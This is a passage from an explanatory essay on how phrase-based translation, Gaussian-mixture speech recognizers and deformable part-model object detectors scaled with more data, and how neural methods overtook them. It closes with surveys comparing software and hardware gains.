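The retuned system beat the phrase-based one at every size tested, so the phrase-based system could only have been ahead below 100,000 words. Newer network designs and training methods added 7.2 points at the smallest size. Splitting rare words into smaller pieces added 4.9 points, and randomly hiding words and parts of the network during training, to keep it from memorising the examples, added 3.4. The retuned system also won on a small Korean-to-English corpus, by 10.4 points to 6.6.

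These are software gains, since the text stayed the same. They also show that a slope can be misleading on its own. The neural system with the older settings had the steepest curve in the table because it started from zero. Retuning made the curve less steep but improved the system at both ends of it. The retuned system still gained about 50% more per doubling than the phrase-based system.

The comparison does not show exactly where Koehn and Knowles's crossover would have moved, because the languages and texts were different. Sennrich and Zhang mention a crossover at 100 million words in the earlier study, but that roughly fits only the phrase-based system with the large language model. They gave neither of their own systems extra text in only one language. A large language model trained on such text could have put the phrase-based system ahead at the smallest data size, where the neural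 system led by 0.7 points, although neural systems can also learn from such text.

Adding text sometimes helped the phrase-based system but harmed the neural one. Khayrallah and Koehn doubled the size of a German-to-English training corpus by adding unfiltered text from the web. The phrase-based system's score rose from 24.0 to 25.2, while the neural system's fell from 27.2 to 17.3. The most damaging errors were "translations" that simply repeated the German sentence. Adding just 5% more text made up of such copies lowered the neural system's score by 9.8 points and the phrase-based system's by 0.2. The difference may arise because a few bad translations have little effect in a table of counts when correct ones are more frequent. Developers could still avoid the damage by cleaning the text first.

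### Neural scores in the old decoder

Researchers added neural networks to phrase-based systems years before neural networks replaced those systems. Schwenk (2008) used a neural language model to re-rank a phrase-based system's best candidate translations and gained more than 2 BLEU points over a strong system.

In 2014 a team led by Jacob Devlin at the research company Raytheon BBN put a neural network inside the decoder. The network predicted each English word from the English words just before it and a window of 11 words in the source sentence. The decoder added the network's score to the weighted sum, like any other feature. For Arabic-to-English translation, adding the network raised the score by 3 points over a strong system that already had a neural language model. Unlike the basic design, the team's decoder used phrases with gaps and grammatical structure, but the rest of the pipeline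 was similar. To make the network fast enough, the team did part of its computation in advance and trained it so that its scores needed no normalising.

This was a hybrid like Stockfish after 2020, but translation systems soon dropped the old decoder, whereas Stockfish kept its search. Only one purely neural system entered the main annual translation contest in 2015. Neural systems won in most of the contest's language pairs in 2016, and nearly all the entries were neural in 2017. Products changed just as fast. In November 2016 Google switched to neural translation between English and eight other languages, and Koehn and Knowles also list the translation company Systran and the World Intellectual Property Organization among the early adopters.

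## Gaussian-mixture speech recognition: returns to more hours of speech

The leading speech recognizers of the 2000s combined a statistical model of how words sound with the same kind of n-gram language model used in phrase-based translation. They scored the sound with *Gaussian mixtures*, which are weighted sums of bell curves. Developers could improve these systems by training them on more hours of transcribed speech and adding more bell curves as the hours grew.

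### From sound to words

Gales and Young (2008), in *The Application of Hidden Markov Models in Speech Recognition*, describe the standard design. Given the sound Y, the recognizer looks for the words w that maximize

p(Y | w) × P(w)

The *acoustic model* estimates p(Y | w), how likely the sound Y is if someone says the words w. The language model estimates P(w), how likely someone is to say those words.

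The program first turns the sound into numbers, and people designed every step of this calculation. Every hundredth of a second, the program takes a window of about 25 milliseconds and measures the energy in around 20 frequency bands, spaced roughly as the human ear separates pitches. A fixed formula smooths these measurements and makes them less correlated. The program then adds figures for how fast each value is changing, which gives a *feature vector* of about 40 numbers.

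A pronunciation dictionary splits each word into *phones*, basic sounds such as the three in "bat". English has about 40. A *hidden Markov model* usually divides each phone into three states, roughly its beginning, middle and end. With each new feature vector, the model either stays in its current state or moves to the next, so it can match both long and short versions of the same phone.

A phone's sound also depends on its neighbours. Pronunciation dictionaries list the same vowel for "mood" and "cool", but the two sound quite different. Developers therefore model each phone separately for every pair of neighbours, which gives 64,000 combinations for 40 phones. Many of these are too rare to learn from, so similar states share parameters, leaving between 1,000 and 10,000 distinct states. The decoder then searches possible word sequences, dropping unlikely ones as it goes.

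Each state has its own Gaussian mixture, which gives the probability density of a feature vector y in that state:

p(y | state) = c₁N(y; μ₁, σ₁²) + c₂N(y; μ₂, σ₂²) + …

N is a bell curve, or Gaussian, with mean μ and variance σ², and the weights c add up to one. Suppose there were only one feature, and a state had two Gaussians with variance 1, one centred on 2 with weight 0.6 and the other centred on 5 with weight 0.4. A measurement of 3 would score 0.6 × 0.242 + 0.4 × 0.054 = 0.167. With several Gaussians, one state can cover different voices and accents.

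With D features, each Gaussian needs D means, D variances and a weight:

parameters = states × Gaussians per state × (2D + 1)

In a 2011 comparison, Microsoft used a telephone-speech recognizer with 9,304 states, 40 Gaussians per state and 39 features, for a total of 29.4 million parameters. Its 309 hours of training speech provided about 300 feature vectors, or three seconds of sound, per Gaussian.

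### Word error rate

Researchers score recognizers by *word error rate*:

(substitutions + deletions + insertions) / number of words in the correct transcript

Suppose someone says "please call me when you get to the train station" and the recognizer writes "please call when you get to the rain station now". It dropped "me", replaced "train" with "rain" and added "now". Those three errors in ten spoken words give an error rate of 30%. The rate can exceed 100% because added words count as errors.

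### Moore's extrapolation

Moore (2003), in *A Comparison of the Data Requirements of Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, used results that Lippmann (1997) had collected to show that recognizers made about ten times as many errors as people. Moore then asked how much training speech would close the gap. The evidence came from Lori Lamel's group, which had trained recognizers of broadcast news on anything from ten minutes to 140 hours. These are the results with human-made transcripts:

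| Hours of training speech | Word error rate | Points gained per doubling since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 53.1% | |
| 1 | 33.3% | 8.5 |
| 33 | 20.7% | 2.5 |
| 67 | 19.1% | 1.6 |
| 123 | 18.0% | 1.3 |

Moore describes the error rate as nearly linear in the logarithm of the hours, although in this series the gain from each doubling clearly shrinks. It shrinks less in proportional terms, from about 9% of the errors per doubling between 1 and 33 hours to 7% between 67 and 123.

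Moore extended the lines to larger amounts of speech. By Moore's estimate, a ten-year-old child has heard about 10,000 hours, but a recognizer trained on that much would still get 10 to 20% of words wrong. Error rates near zero would take 600,000 to 800,000 hours on one set of results and 3 to 10 million on another, or between 4 and 70 human lifetimes of listening. The lines can't stay straight indefinitely, because they would eventually predict fewer than zero errors. If the gains kept shrinking, recognizers would need even more speech. Moore concluded that more data alone would not be enough and that researchers needed methods whose errors fell faster as data grew.

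More text also reduced errors. In another of the group's experiments, a recognizer produced its own training transcripts. With 135 hours of speech, the error rate fell from 37.4% to 23.4% when the language model was built from more than a billion words of text instead of 1.8 million.

### Larger mixtures for larger collections

The amount of transcribed telephone speech jumped in 2004, when EARS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, gave its participants about 1,900 new hours of conversations. A Cambridge University team first added the new speech without enlarging its acoustic model, and later enlarged the model while keeping the speech the same. Its results come from two sets of slides, *Experiments with Fisher Data* (Evermann, Jia and colleagues, 2004) and *Progress in English Conversational Telephone Speech Transcription* (Sim, Gales and colleagues, 2005). All the error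 rates are for the same six hours of test conversations from 2003, with one pass of recognition:

| Hours | States | Gaussians per state | Errors, standard training | Errors, discriminative training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | 6,000 | 28 | 30.8% | 25.9% |
| 800 | 6,000 | 28 | 30.5% | 25.1% |
| 2,200 | 6,000 | 28 | 30.2% | 24.2% |
| 2,200 | 9,000 | 36 | 29.0% | 23.3% |
| 2,200 | 15,000 | 36 | 28.3% | 23.1% |

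Standard training fits the Gaussians to the sounds of each state. *Discriminative training* then adjusts them so that the correct transcript scores better than the wrong ones.

With standard training and a fixed number of Gaussians, more than five times as much speech lowered the error rate by only 0.6 points, or about 0.2 per doubling. Tripling the number of Gaussians on the same recordings lowered it by another 1.9 points, so most of the apparent plateau came from a model that was too small for its data. Evermann and colleagues had already noted that they needed to investigate the number of parameters.

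With discriminative training, more speech and a larger model together cut the error rate from 25.9% to 23.1%, or 1.1 points per doubling of the data. The last increase in model size, from 9,000 to 15,000 states, accounted for only 0.2 points of that reduction. The largest collection also included 360 hours of older recordings, so it differed from the others in more than size.

Prasad, Matsoukas and colleagues (2005), in *The 2004 BBN/LIMSI 20xRT English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition System*, separated the value of the new recordings from the value of their transcripts. Their acoustic model went from 370 to 2,300 hours, and they nearly doubled its Gaussians, from 442,000 to 843,000. On the same 2003 test, the error rate changed as follows:

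| | Old language model | Language model with new transcripts |
|---|---|---|
| 370 hours of speech | 24.6% | 23.3% |
| 2,300 hours of speech | 23.0% | 21.5% |

The extra speech gave a 1.6-point improvement with the old language model, or 0.6 points per doubling. The two improvements are nearly additive, with an interaction of 0.2 points.

Using so much speech also took a lot of computing, so Prasad and colleagues first had to make the basic training of their acoustic models four times as efficient. Their finished system had an error rate of 13.5% on the programme's progress test, down from 17.5% for the previous year's system, and ran 26 times faster. Soltau, Kingsbury and colleagues report in *The IBM 2004 Conversational Telephony System for Rich Transcription* that IBM's entry that year cut errors by about 21% with 2,100 hours of speech and several new techniques.

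Gains were similarly small on broadcast news. *BN-E Experiments in Cambridge* (2005) reports that increasing the amount of speech from 1,350 to 2,210 hours lowered the error rates of individual systems, which started at 13 to 15%, by 0.1 to 0.5 points.

On these tests, each doubling of speech still removed roughly 2 to 5% of the remaining errors at around 2,000 hours, provided the developers let the mixtures grow. Errors were therefore still falling, though slowly, whereas the strong version of Sutton's claim requires them to level off.

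### 309 hours against 2,000

The result that did most to end the mixtures' lead came from Microsoft. Seide, Li and Yu (2011), in *Conversational Speech Transcription Using Context-Dependent Deep Neural Networks*, replaced the Gaussian mixtures with a neural network and cut the error rate on recorded phone calls from 27.4% to 18.5%. Hinton, Deng and colleagues (2012), in *Deep Neural Networks for Acoustic Modeling in Speech Recognition*, set this result beside a mixture system with far more training speech:

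| Acoustic model | Hours | Parameters (millions) | Errors, 2000 test | Errors, 2003 test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixture, one pass | 309 | 29.4 | 23.6% | 27.4% |
| Network, one hidden layer | 309 | 43.6 | 26.0% | 29.4% |
| The same, with neighbouring vectors | 309 | 45.1 | 22.4% | 25.7% |
| Network, seven hidden layers | 309 | 45.1 | 17.1% | 19.6% |
| The same, refined | 309 | 15.2 | 16.1% | 18.5% |
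| Mixture, adapted, several passes | 2,000 | 102.4 | 17.1% | 18.6% |

The refined network matched or slightly beat a mixture trained on nearly seven times as much speech, with as many Gaussians as that speech could support at the time. The mixture also used *speaker adaptation*, which adjusted it to each caller's voice, and it processed the recordings several times and combined the outputs of different passes. The network processed each call once, with no adaptation. Both mixtures in the table had discriminative training.

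The mixture in the last row also had adaptation and additional passes, so that row can't be used to measure how much 2,000 hours of speech helped mixtures. The two mixtures differ by 8.8 points on the 2003 test, but a similar increase in speech made a difference of only 1.6 to 2.8 points in the Cambridge and BBN experiments. Most of the 8.8 points therefore probably came from adaptation and the additional passes.

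The 2,000-hour system wasn't the best mixture system on that test, either. The 2003 column covers half of the 2003 evaluation, and the Cambridge team reported separate results for the same half. Its full 2003 system had only 360 hours of training speech and scored 18.4%, about the same as the network eight years later. Its 2004 system, with 2,180 hours and better language models, reached 14.1%. Both systems used adaptation and multiple passes, and took up to ten seconds to process each second of speech. These results mean that the network's clear advantage in 2011 was over a mixture in the same simple, one-pass recognizer. They don't show that the mixture was the better acoustic model, because developers could add adaptation and multiple passes to a network too.

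The other tasks that Hinton and colleagues review fit this reading. On Google's voice input, a neural network made 23% fewer errors than the Gaussian mixture, even though the mixture was trained on much more than the network's 5,870 hours of speech. On Microsoft's voice search, with 24 hours of training speech, the network reduced the share of sentences containing an error by 16%. The two smallest improvements were 9% on YouTube videos and 7% on broadcast news, where the mixture already had speaker adaptation.

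### What held the mixtures back

A large enough Gaussian mixture can represent any distribution of sounds, but it needed a lot of speech to learn one. Hinton and colleagues compare the problem to describing points close to the surface of a sphere. A suitable formula needs only a few numbers, but covering the surface takes a huge number of simple bell curves. Each Gaussian also learns only from the small share of sounds near it, whereas most of the training speech helps set each weight in a neural network.

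Mixtures were also poor at using context. Each feature vector covers 25 milliseconds, and the vectors before and after it help to identify the sound. But neighbouring vectors are strongly correlated, and the usual mixtures work well only if the features are nearly independent. The network, by contrast, took in five neighbouring vectors on each side.

In the Microsoft results, a network with one hidden layer and no neighbouring vectors had a higher error rate than the mixture, at 29.4% against 27.4%. Adding the neighbouring vectors cut the network's error rate by 3.7 points, which put it 1.7 points below the mixture's. Rearranging about the same number of parameters into seven layers cut it by another 6.1 points, so most of the deep network's lead over the mixture came from its extra layers.

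Researchers at IBM tested whether the mixtures or their inputs were at fault by giving mixtures features that a network had learned. They trained a six-layer network to recognize 384 kinds of speech state, and a second network compressed its 384 outputs to 40 numbers. An ordinary mixture, with as many states and Gaussians as before, then modelled those 40 numbers in place of the usual features. On broadcast news, the error rates were:

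| Mixture system | 50 hours | 430 hours |
|---|---|---|
| Usual features | 18.8% | 16.0% |
| Learned features | 17.5% | 15.5% |
| Both systems combined | 16.4% | 15.0% |

At 50 hours, a network that replaced the mixture entirely also scored 17.5%, so learned features had closed the whole gap between Gaussian mixtures and networks. The weak part of the old system was its input. The gap on this task was small to begin with, though, and the "usual" features already included speaker adaptation and discriminative training.

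The learned features did not make the mixture improve faster with more speech. Between 50 and 430 hours, the mixture with the usual features improved by 2.8 points and the one with learned features by 2.0. The IBM team had tripled the number of Gaussians in both. There is little evidence on how quickly a full neural system improved. On Microsoft's voice search, doubling the transcribed speech from 24 to 48 hours cut the network's sentence errors by 7%. Moore's figures for mixtures between 33 and 67 hours give a similar fall of 8% in word errors per doubling. The tasks and measures differ too much to show which improved faster, but most of the network's early lead seems to come from making fewer errors with the same amount of speech.

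One hand-designed step did make the networks less accurate. Engineers had chosen the usual features partly because their values are nearly independent, which suits Gaussians. On a small test of phone recognition, the best networks had an error rate of 22.4% with those features and 20.7% with the simpler energy measurements from which engineers compute them. The best mixture system listed for that test had an error rate of 21.7%, so the networks did better only after researchers removed the step designed for Gaussians. This supports Sutton's view that built-in knowledge can hold back a general method.

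The comparison fits Sutton's account less well on computing power. Hinton and colleagues thought the networks' biggest disadvantage was that their training was hard to divide among the machines of a large cluster, whereas mixture training divided well. Graphics processors made network training 10 to 100 times faster, but training remained a bottleneck. So in 2012 the engineered method made better use of large clusters, but it performed worse because the network learned more from the same speech.

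### How long the rest of the system lasted

The first successful neural networks replaced only the Gaussian mixtures. These recognizers were called hybrids because they kept the hidden Markov states, pronunciation dictionary, language model and decoder. A network estimates the probability of each state given the sound, but the decoder needs the probability of the sound given the state. By Bayes' rule, dividing the network's output by the state's overall frequency gives a score proportional to the probability the decoder needs. If the network assigns 0.3 to a silence state that makes up 30% of the training speech and 0.2 to a vowel state that makes up 1%, the scores are 1 and 20, so the sound is much stronger evidence for the vowel.

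Researchers also used mixture systems to produce the networks' training labels, which identified the state each feature vector belonged to. Google's mixture recognizer labelled all 5,870 hours of speech used to train the network that replaced it.

By 2014, deep networks were a central part of nearly all leading recognizers, according to *Building DNN Acoustic Models for Large Vocabulary Speech Recognition* (2014). The most accurate telephone-speech systems of 2017 still used hidden Markov models. By then researchers had also trained networks that turned sound directly into words. One of these, trained on about 125,000 hours of YouTube speech, came close to the best systems that combined neural networks with hidden Markov models.

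OpenAI's Whisper, released in 2022, has no hidden Markov states or pronunciation dictionary. It learned from more than 75 years of speech (over 650,000 hours), according to AlphaGalileo's *Automatic Speech Recognition on Par with Humans in Noisy Conditions*. The version that outperformed human listeners in noise learned from more than 500 years (about 4.4 million hours). Moore had called such amounts "fantastic" when he extrapolated from the recognizers of 2003. Neural networks also needed more than a child's 10,000 hours to reach human accuracy, but by then developers could collect millions of hours and train a network on them.

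## Object detection with templates and parts: a measured plateau

An object detector finds the cars, cats or chairs in a photograph and draws a box around each one. Before neural networks took over, the leading detectors compared the image with templates of whole objects and their parts. As with Gaussian mixtures in speech recognition, developers could train these detectors on more labelled examples and add templates as the examples grew. Running a finished detector on a faster computer only produced the same boxes sooner. In 2012, while these detectors still led, researchers reported that ten times the usual training data helped very little.

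### How a part model scores an image

The standard design was the *deformable part model*, which Felzenszwalb, McAllester and Ramanan presented in 2008 in *A Discriminatively Trained, Multiscale, Deformable Part Model*. The program first measures how sharply and in which direction the brightness changes at each pixel. It then divides the image into small square cells and summarises each one as a *histogram of oriented gradients*, which lists the amount of change in each direction. A bicycle wheel produces much the same histograms whether the bicycle is red or blue.

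A template is a grid of weights, one for each number in the histograms it covers. To match it against a region of the image, the program multiplies each number by its weight and adds up the products. A coarse *root template* covers the whole object, and usually eight finer *part templates* cover smaller regions, such as a wheel. The program tries them at every position, on copies of the image at many sizes, so that it can find both large and small objects. Each part has a usual place within the object but may shift away from it at a cost:

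score(p) = R(p) + Σᵢ maxₛ [Pᵢ(p + aᵢ + s) − dᵢ(s)] + b

Here p is the position of the object, R is the match of the root template and Pᵢ is the match of part i. For each part, aᵢ is its usual place, s is its shift from that place and dᵢ(s) is the penalty for the shift. The constant b makes the scores of different templates comparable.

Suppose a bicycle model has two parts. The root template matches with 1.2, b is −1.5, and a shift costs 0.1 times the square of its distance in cells. In this invented example, the wheel template fits best three cells to the right of its usual place:

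| Shift of the wheel | Match | Cost | Match minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.3 | 0 | 0.3 |
| 1 cell right | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.8 |
| 3 cells right | 1.4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |

The program shifts the wheel by one cell because that gives the best balance. If the other part scores 0.6 in its usual place, the total is 1.2 + 0.8 + 0.6 − 1.5 = 1.1. Without the shift, the total would be 0.6.

One set of templates cannot fit both the side and the front of a bicycle, so the standard model has six sets for each class of object and uses whichever scores highest. The part model counts as hand-engineered because people designed the histograms, the division into root and parts, and the form of the penalty for displaced parts, although the computer fits the weights to examples.

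The training photographs have a box around each object but no labels for its parts. Felzenszwalb, Girshick and colleagues (2009), in *Object Detection with Discriminatively Trained Part-Based Models*, therefore treat the part positions as *latent*, or hidden. The computer uses its current templates to find the best part positions in each example, then holds those positions fixed and adjusts the weights so that the examples score high and background regions score low. It repeats both steps because better templates give better positions. The photographs contain far too many background regions to train on them all, so the computer finds and trains on those that the current model mistakes for objects.

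### Average precision

The main test of these detectors was an annual contest, the PASCAL Visual Object Classes challenge (VOC), with 20 classes from aeroplanes to televisions. Everingham, Eslami and colleagues, in *The Pascal Visual Object Classes Challenge*, the organizers' retrospective, give the rule for a correct detection:

overlap = area inside both boxes / area inside either box

A detection counts as correct only if the overlap between the program's box and the true one exceeds 50%. For two square boxes 100 pixels wide, a sideways error of 30 pixels gives 54% and passes, while an error of 40 gives 43% and fails. If a program draws five boxes around the same car, four count as mistakes.

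The detector gives each box a confidence, and the organizers rank the boxes by it. At each point in the ranking, *precision* is the share of boxes so far that are correct, and *recall* is the share of all the objects found so far. *Average precision* is the average of the precision over all levels of recall. Suppose the test images contain four bicycles, and a detector's five boxes, in ranked order, are right, right, wrong, right and wrong. The precision is 100%, 100% and 75% when the detector finds the first, second and third bicycles. It never finds the fourth, which counts as zero, so the average precision is 69%. The contest score is the mean of the average precision over the 20 classes.

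### The contest record from 2007 to 2012

The 2008 part model doubled the best average precision from the 2006 contest for detecting people, and beat the best 2007 results in 10 of the 20 classes. Its developers also released their code, and many later entrants built on it. Shapiro, in *Recognition IV*, a set of course slides taken mostly from Ross Girshick, one of those developers, charts the best score each year. The number of labelled training objects comes from Everingham and colleagues:

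| Year | Best score | Training objects | Main ingredients |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | 17% | – | Part model |
| 2008 | 23% | 12,684 | Part model, visual words |
| 2009 | 28% | 19,539 | Part model, several kinds of features |
| 2010 | 37% | 26,691 | Extended part model |
| 2011 | 41% | 31,561 | The same, with several kinds of features and proposed regions |
| 2012 | 41% | 31,561 | Proposed regions, extended part model, several kinds of features |

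*Visual words* are typical small image patches, and a detector can describe a region by counting how often each one occurs in it.

The slides label the last years "increasing complexity & plateau". But the best score stopped rising in 2012, the same year the organizers stopped adding new photographs for detection. The yearly scores are also not strictly comparable, because the test images changed each year and in 2010 the organizers began calculating average precision from every point on the precision-recall curve instead of a few fixed levels of recall. When they scored all the entries from 2009 to 2012 on the 2009 test images, the best result for most classes still rose gradually.

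Many of the later gains came from adding to the part model. The 2010 winners, from the Chinese Academy of Sciences, added a second kind of image feature and used *context*, or evidence from the rest of the photograph. A confident detection of a sofa, for example, might make a nearby television more plausible. In 2012 a team from Oxford used the part model only to find 100 candidates, then scored those again with two more descriptions of each region and two models of context. It averaged 39.1% over the 20 classes, behind the winners, from Amsterdam, at 40.9%. The Amsterdam program divided the image into segments to find promising regions. Because it no longer had to examine every position, it had time to use features that took more computation.

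Results on the 2010 test images allow a rough estimate of how much the additions contributed. A later release of the part model, with its own simple context step, scored 33.4%. The contest winner had scored about 37%, and SegDPM, a 2013 system that combined part models with image segmentation and more context, reached 40.4%. The additions therefore contributed up to 7 points, about half of the rise from 28% in 2009 to 41% in 2011.

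Progress without neural networks stayed slow. *Detection datasets results*, a list that researchers maintain, gives 40.6% for a 2014 method on the final contest's data, no better than the 2012 winner's score.

### Ten times the training data

Developers could respond to the slowdown by collecting more photographs or designing a better model. In *Do We Need More Training Data?*, an expanded version of their 2012 paper, Zhu, Vondrick and colleagues (2015) tested which would help more. One of them, Deva Ramanan, had helped develop the part model.

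The researchers chose 11 PASCAL classes with few training examples, because those seemed most likely to benefit from more. They collected photographs from the same website as the contest organizers and paid online workers to draw the boxes, which increased the training set from 6,167 objects to 81,075. They took care to match the original data. When they showed someone pairs of horses, one from each collection, and asked which was the better example, the person chose the new one 51% of the time.

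Most of the experiments used templates without movable parts. The computer sorted the examples of a class into up to 16 groups by appearance and trained one template on each group. This let Zhu and colleagues vary the number of examples and templates separately.

At first, extra data sometimes made the detectors worse. Training balances fitting the examples against keeping the weights small, to prevent the template from memorising them. If the setting that controls this balance stays the same, doubling the number of examples roughly doubles the emphasis on fitting them. Performance rose again once the team chose a new setting for each amount of data. Most detectors at the time used a fixed setting, so poor tuning may explain some of the apparent limits in other people's results.

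Cleaner training data could matter more than extra data. A template trained only on faces seen from the front beat one trained on those faces plus others seen from the side. On the same training images, the front-only template made 470 errors and the mixed one made 900. The training method gives very badly fitting examples too much influence, so a few unusual views can spoil a template. Using several templates helps partly because those examples can be assigned to a different template. In a bicycle detector with eight templates, one template alone scored 29.4%, compared with 29.7% for all eight. Sorting the examples by hand instead of automatically improved results by 2% to 5%.

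After these corrections, performance nearly stopped improving at about 10 templates and 100 examples for each. On a logarithmic axis the curves for the 11 classes still rose in roughly straight lines, but very slowly. Extending the steepest line, Zhu and colleagues estimated that reaching 95% on motorbikes would take a trillion examples, 27 doublings more than the 8,666 they had.

### What sharing parts added

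A part model can be seen as a collection of rigid templates, one for every arrangement of its parts. Zhu and colleagues put the number of arrangements in their models at about 10²⁰. The program can work out the best place for each part in turn instead of trying every arrangement. The templates also share their parts, so a wheel learned from one bicycle helps the model recognise other bicycles, and the model can form arrangements that never occurred in training.

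To see which of these abilities mattered, the researchers built a version that shared parts but could use only arrangements from the training images. These are the results for finding faces:

| Face detector | Average precision |
|---|---|
| Rigid templates | 76% |
| Standard part model | 79% |
| Hand-marked parts, only arrangements seen in training | 85% |
| Hand-marked parts, new arrangements allowed | 91% |

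The rigid templates were trained on 900 faces, and the best model on fewer than 200. The team extrapolated that the rigid templates would need 10 billion faces to match the best model. Matching it would require a gain of 15 points over 23 doublings of the training data, or about 0.6 points per doubling. On buses, rigid templates scored 56% and part models scored 63 to 64%.

All these detectors used the same gradient histograms, so the histograms alone had not caused the rigid templates' plateau. Zhu and colleagues expected the largest gains to come from better representations and learning algorithms. They thought the most promising directions were sharing parts, building new templates from old pieces and labelling examples so that matching parts lined up. They doubted a view common at the time that researchers should concentrate on better image features.

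The gain from hand-marked parts with few examples fits the left side of Chung's sketch, and the nearly flat curves fit the right. Those curves support the strong version of Sutton's claim better than any of the results for chess, translation or speech. But Zhu and colleagues tested the part model much less thoroughly than the rigid templates. They report that it also levelled off on the data they had, even when they combined several part models, but they examined it closely only on faces and buses. No class had more than about 14,000 examples, though researchers later tested fixed image features on far larger collections.

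*Context Forest for efficient object detection with large mixture models* (2015) describes another test, which trained part models on 1% to 100% of a data set. More data improved them modestly for both classes tested. A rival method, which trains a separate template on each example, improved without levelling off, and the share of objects it found rose by more than 20%. With the full data set, it was still less accurate than the part model.

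### R-CNN and a million extra photographs

The neural system that overtook part models came partly from the same people. *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation* (Girshick, Donahue and colleagues, 2013) introduced R-CNN, short for "regions with CNN features". A CNN, or *convolutional neural network*, applies small learned filters across an image and then applies further filters to the results. R-CNN uses the Amsterdam team's method to propose about 2,000 regions. It stretches each region to a fixed size, passes it through the network to get 4,096 numbers, and scores those numbers with a separate simple classifier for each class.

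| Detector | 2007 test | 2010 test |
|---|---|---|
| Part model | 33.7% | 33.4% |
| SegDPM | – | 40.4% |
| R-CNN | 54.2% | 50.2% |
| R-CNN with corrected boxes | 58.5% | 53.7% |
| The same, with a 16-layer network | 66.0% | – |

The system in the row for corrected boxes also adjusts each box to fit the object better, an idea taken from the part model.

The comparison was unequal in both data and computation. R-CNN's network was first trained to classify 1.2 million photographs from ImageNet, about 100 times as many as in the final PASCAL training set. These photographs had labels for the whole image but no boxes. Girshick and colleagues then trained the network further on PASCAL images, which added 8 points. They thought the available detection data alone was too scarce to train such a large network. PASCAL had a separate category for detectors that used outside data, but nobody entered it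 in 2012.

These results do not show how well a part model would have done with the extra photographs. It would have needed boxes around the objects, and the results of Zhu and colleagues suggest that it would have gained little. A neural network alone was also not enough to beat the part model, since another neural detector from the same period scored only 30.5% on the 2007 test.

R-CNN also showed signs of a plateau when its features stayed fixed. In an experiment with 200 classes, the team trained only the final classifiers and left the network unchanged. Adding up to 500 examples per class raised the score from 20.9% to 24.1%, but raising the limit to 1,000 made no difference. Training the network further on a small set of images brought the score to 26.5%, and adding up to 1,000 examples per class to that training brought it to 29.7%. Simple classifiers on fixed features levelled off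 quickly whether people had designed the features or a network had learned them, but the learned system could also use more examples to change its features.

R-CNN needed 13 seconds per image on a graphics processor or 53 on an ordinary processor. The 16-layer network was more accurate but took about seven times as long to run. According to Shapiro's slides, a software redesign called Fast R-CNN soon cut the time per image with a 16-layer network from 47 seconds to 0.32, excluding the time to propose regions, and training time from 84 hours to 9.5. It also scored slightly higher, at 66.9%.

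Learned detectors used ensembles too. Guo and Gould (2015) combined several R-CNN networks of different designs, added training images from a larger collection, and reached what was then the best result on the 2012 test.

### Part models with learned features

Before R-CNN appeared, researchers tried to improve the part model by learning its features. One method supplemented the gradient histograms with features that recognise typical pieces of outline, and gained 2.5 points over its own baseline on the 2007 test. Another replaced the histograms with combinations of small learned patterns and gained 4 points, but both methods still scored below 35%.

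Girshick, Iandola and colleagues (2014), in *Deformable Part Models are Convolutional Neural Networks*, instead took the features from the convolutional layers of the ImageNet network. They did not train the network any further, and fitted the templates with the part model's usual procedure. On the 2007 test, the results were:

| Features | Root template only | With eight parts |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient histograms | 25.2% | 33.7% |
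| Learned features | 43.3% | 44.4% |

Movable parts added 8.5 points with gradient histograms but only about 1 with learned features. Each learned feature covers a patch 163 pixels wide, and some already respond to a cat's head or a person's face, so the network had in effect learned its own parts. Removing the explicit parts and letting every learned feature shift by one cell without penalty gave a better result, 45.2%.

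These results help to explain R-CNN's lead. Without further training on PASCAL, and with nearly the same features as the modified part model, R-CNN scored about the same, 44.2%. The learned features therefore account for roughly half of the 20-point gap between the old part model and R-CNN before box correction. Most of the rest came from R-CNN's upper layers and from training the network on detection. Zhu and colleagues were right to expect more from better models than from more examples for the same templates, but they underestimated the gain from better features, which were learned from a much larger set of labelled images.

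The same paper shows that the part model's calculation can be written exactly as a convolutional network. Matching a template at every position is a convolution, the basic operation of such a network. Choosing the best shift for each part generalizes *max pooling*, a standard step that keeps the highest value in a small neighbourhood. The part model takes the highest value over the whole image, after subtracting a learned penalty for distance. Another convolution adds each part's score to the root's, and a final step keeps the highest-scoring set of templates.

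Written this way, the human-designed structure can be trained together with the features. *End-to-End Integration of a Convolutional Network, Deformable Parts Model and Non-Maximum Suppression* (2014) combined a network, a part model and the step that removes duplicate boxes into one system. Some later neural detectors also used movable parts. *Deformable Part-based Fully Convolutional Network for Object Detection* (2017) describes a network that learns to divide each region into parts and adjust their positions without part labels.

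## How software gains compared with hardware gains

Translation systems, speech recognizers and part-based detectors improved mainly when developers had more data. Chess programs, solvers and weather models could use more computing power directly. Several researchers have tried to estimate how much of the progress in such fields came from faster machines and how much from better programs. Their answers seem to conflict, with estimates of hardware's share ranging from 23% to 88% for chess alone.

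### Surveys of many fields

In 2013, Grace used existing competition results, rating lists and records to survey progress in six areas: logic solvers, chess and Go, factoring large numbers, physics simulations, optimization and machine learning. Where she could, she estimated the contribution of faster hardware and attributed the rest of the improvement to software. Software gains were roughly 50 to 100% as large as hardware gains, so software supplied roughly a third to a half of the total.

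The quality of the evidence varied. Logic-solver competitions ran every program on the same machines, and Grace had 190,074 running times from the 2007, 2009 and 2011 contests. Performance improved by 5 to 15% a year, depending on the type of problem. In factoring, the record grew by about 5.5 digits a year for two decades while computing power rose ten-thousand-fold, but Grace could not tell how much of that rise came from better hardware. Chess programs gained about 50 Elo points a year over four decades, and the "very noisy" estimates were consistent with hardware accounting for about half of the gain.

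Thompson and colleagues used a different method in 2022. For each program or forecasting system, they recorded how well it performed and how much computing power it had at the time. They then fitted a straight line to performance against the logarithm of computing power. The last column below gives the share of the variation in performance that the line accounts for:

| Field | Observations | Gain from ten times the computing power | Variation explained |
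|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% |
| US temperature forecasts | 18–22 | 0.30–0.36°F less error | 73–94% |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% |
| Oil exploration (BP) | 33 | 43 percentage points more successful wells | 85% |

The chess programs date from 1957 to 2019. Their ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the computer championship after that. The protein result is weak because only 5 of about 200 papers gave enough information to estimate computing power. For oil, Thompson and colleagues first removed the trend over time, since drilling gets harder as companies use up the easy sites. The Go and protein data also include learned systems, such as AlphaGo Zero and AlphaFold, so they don't cover only hand-engineered methods.

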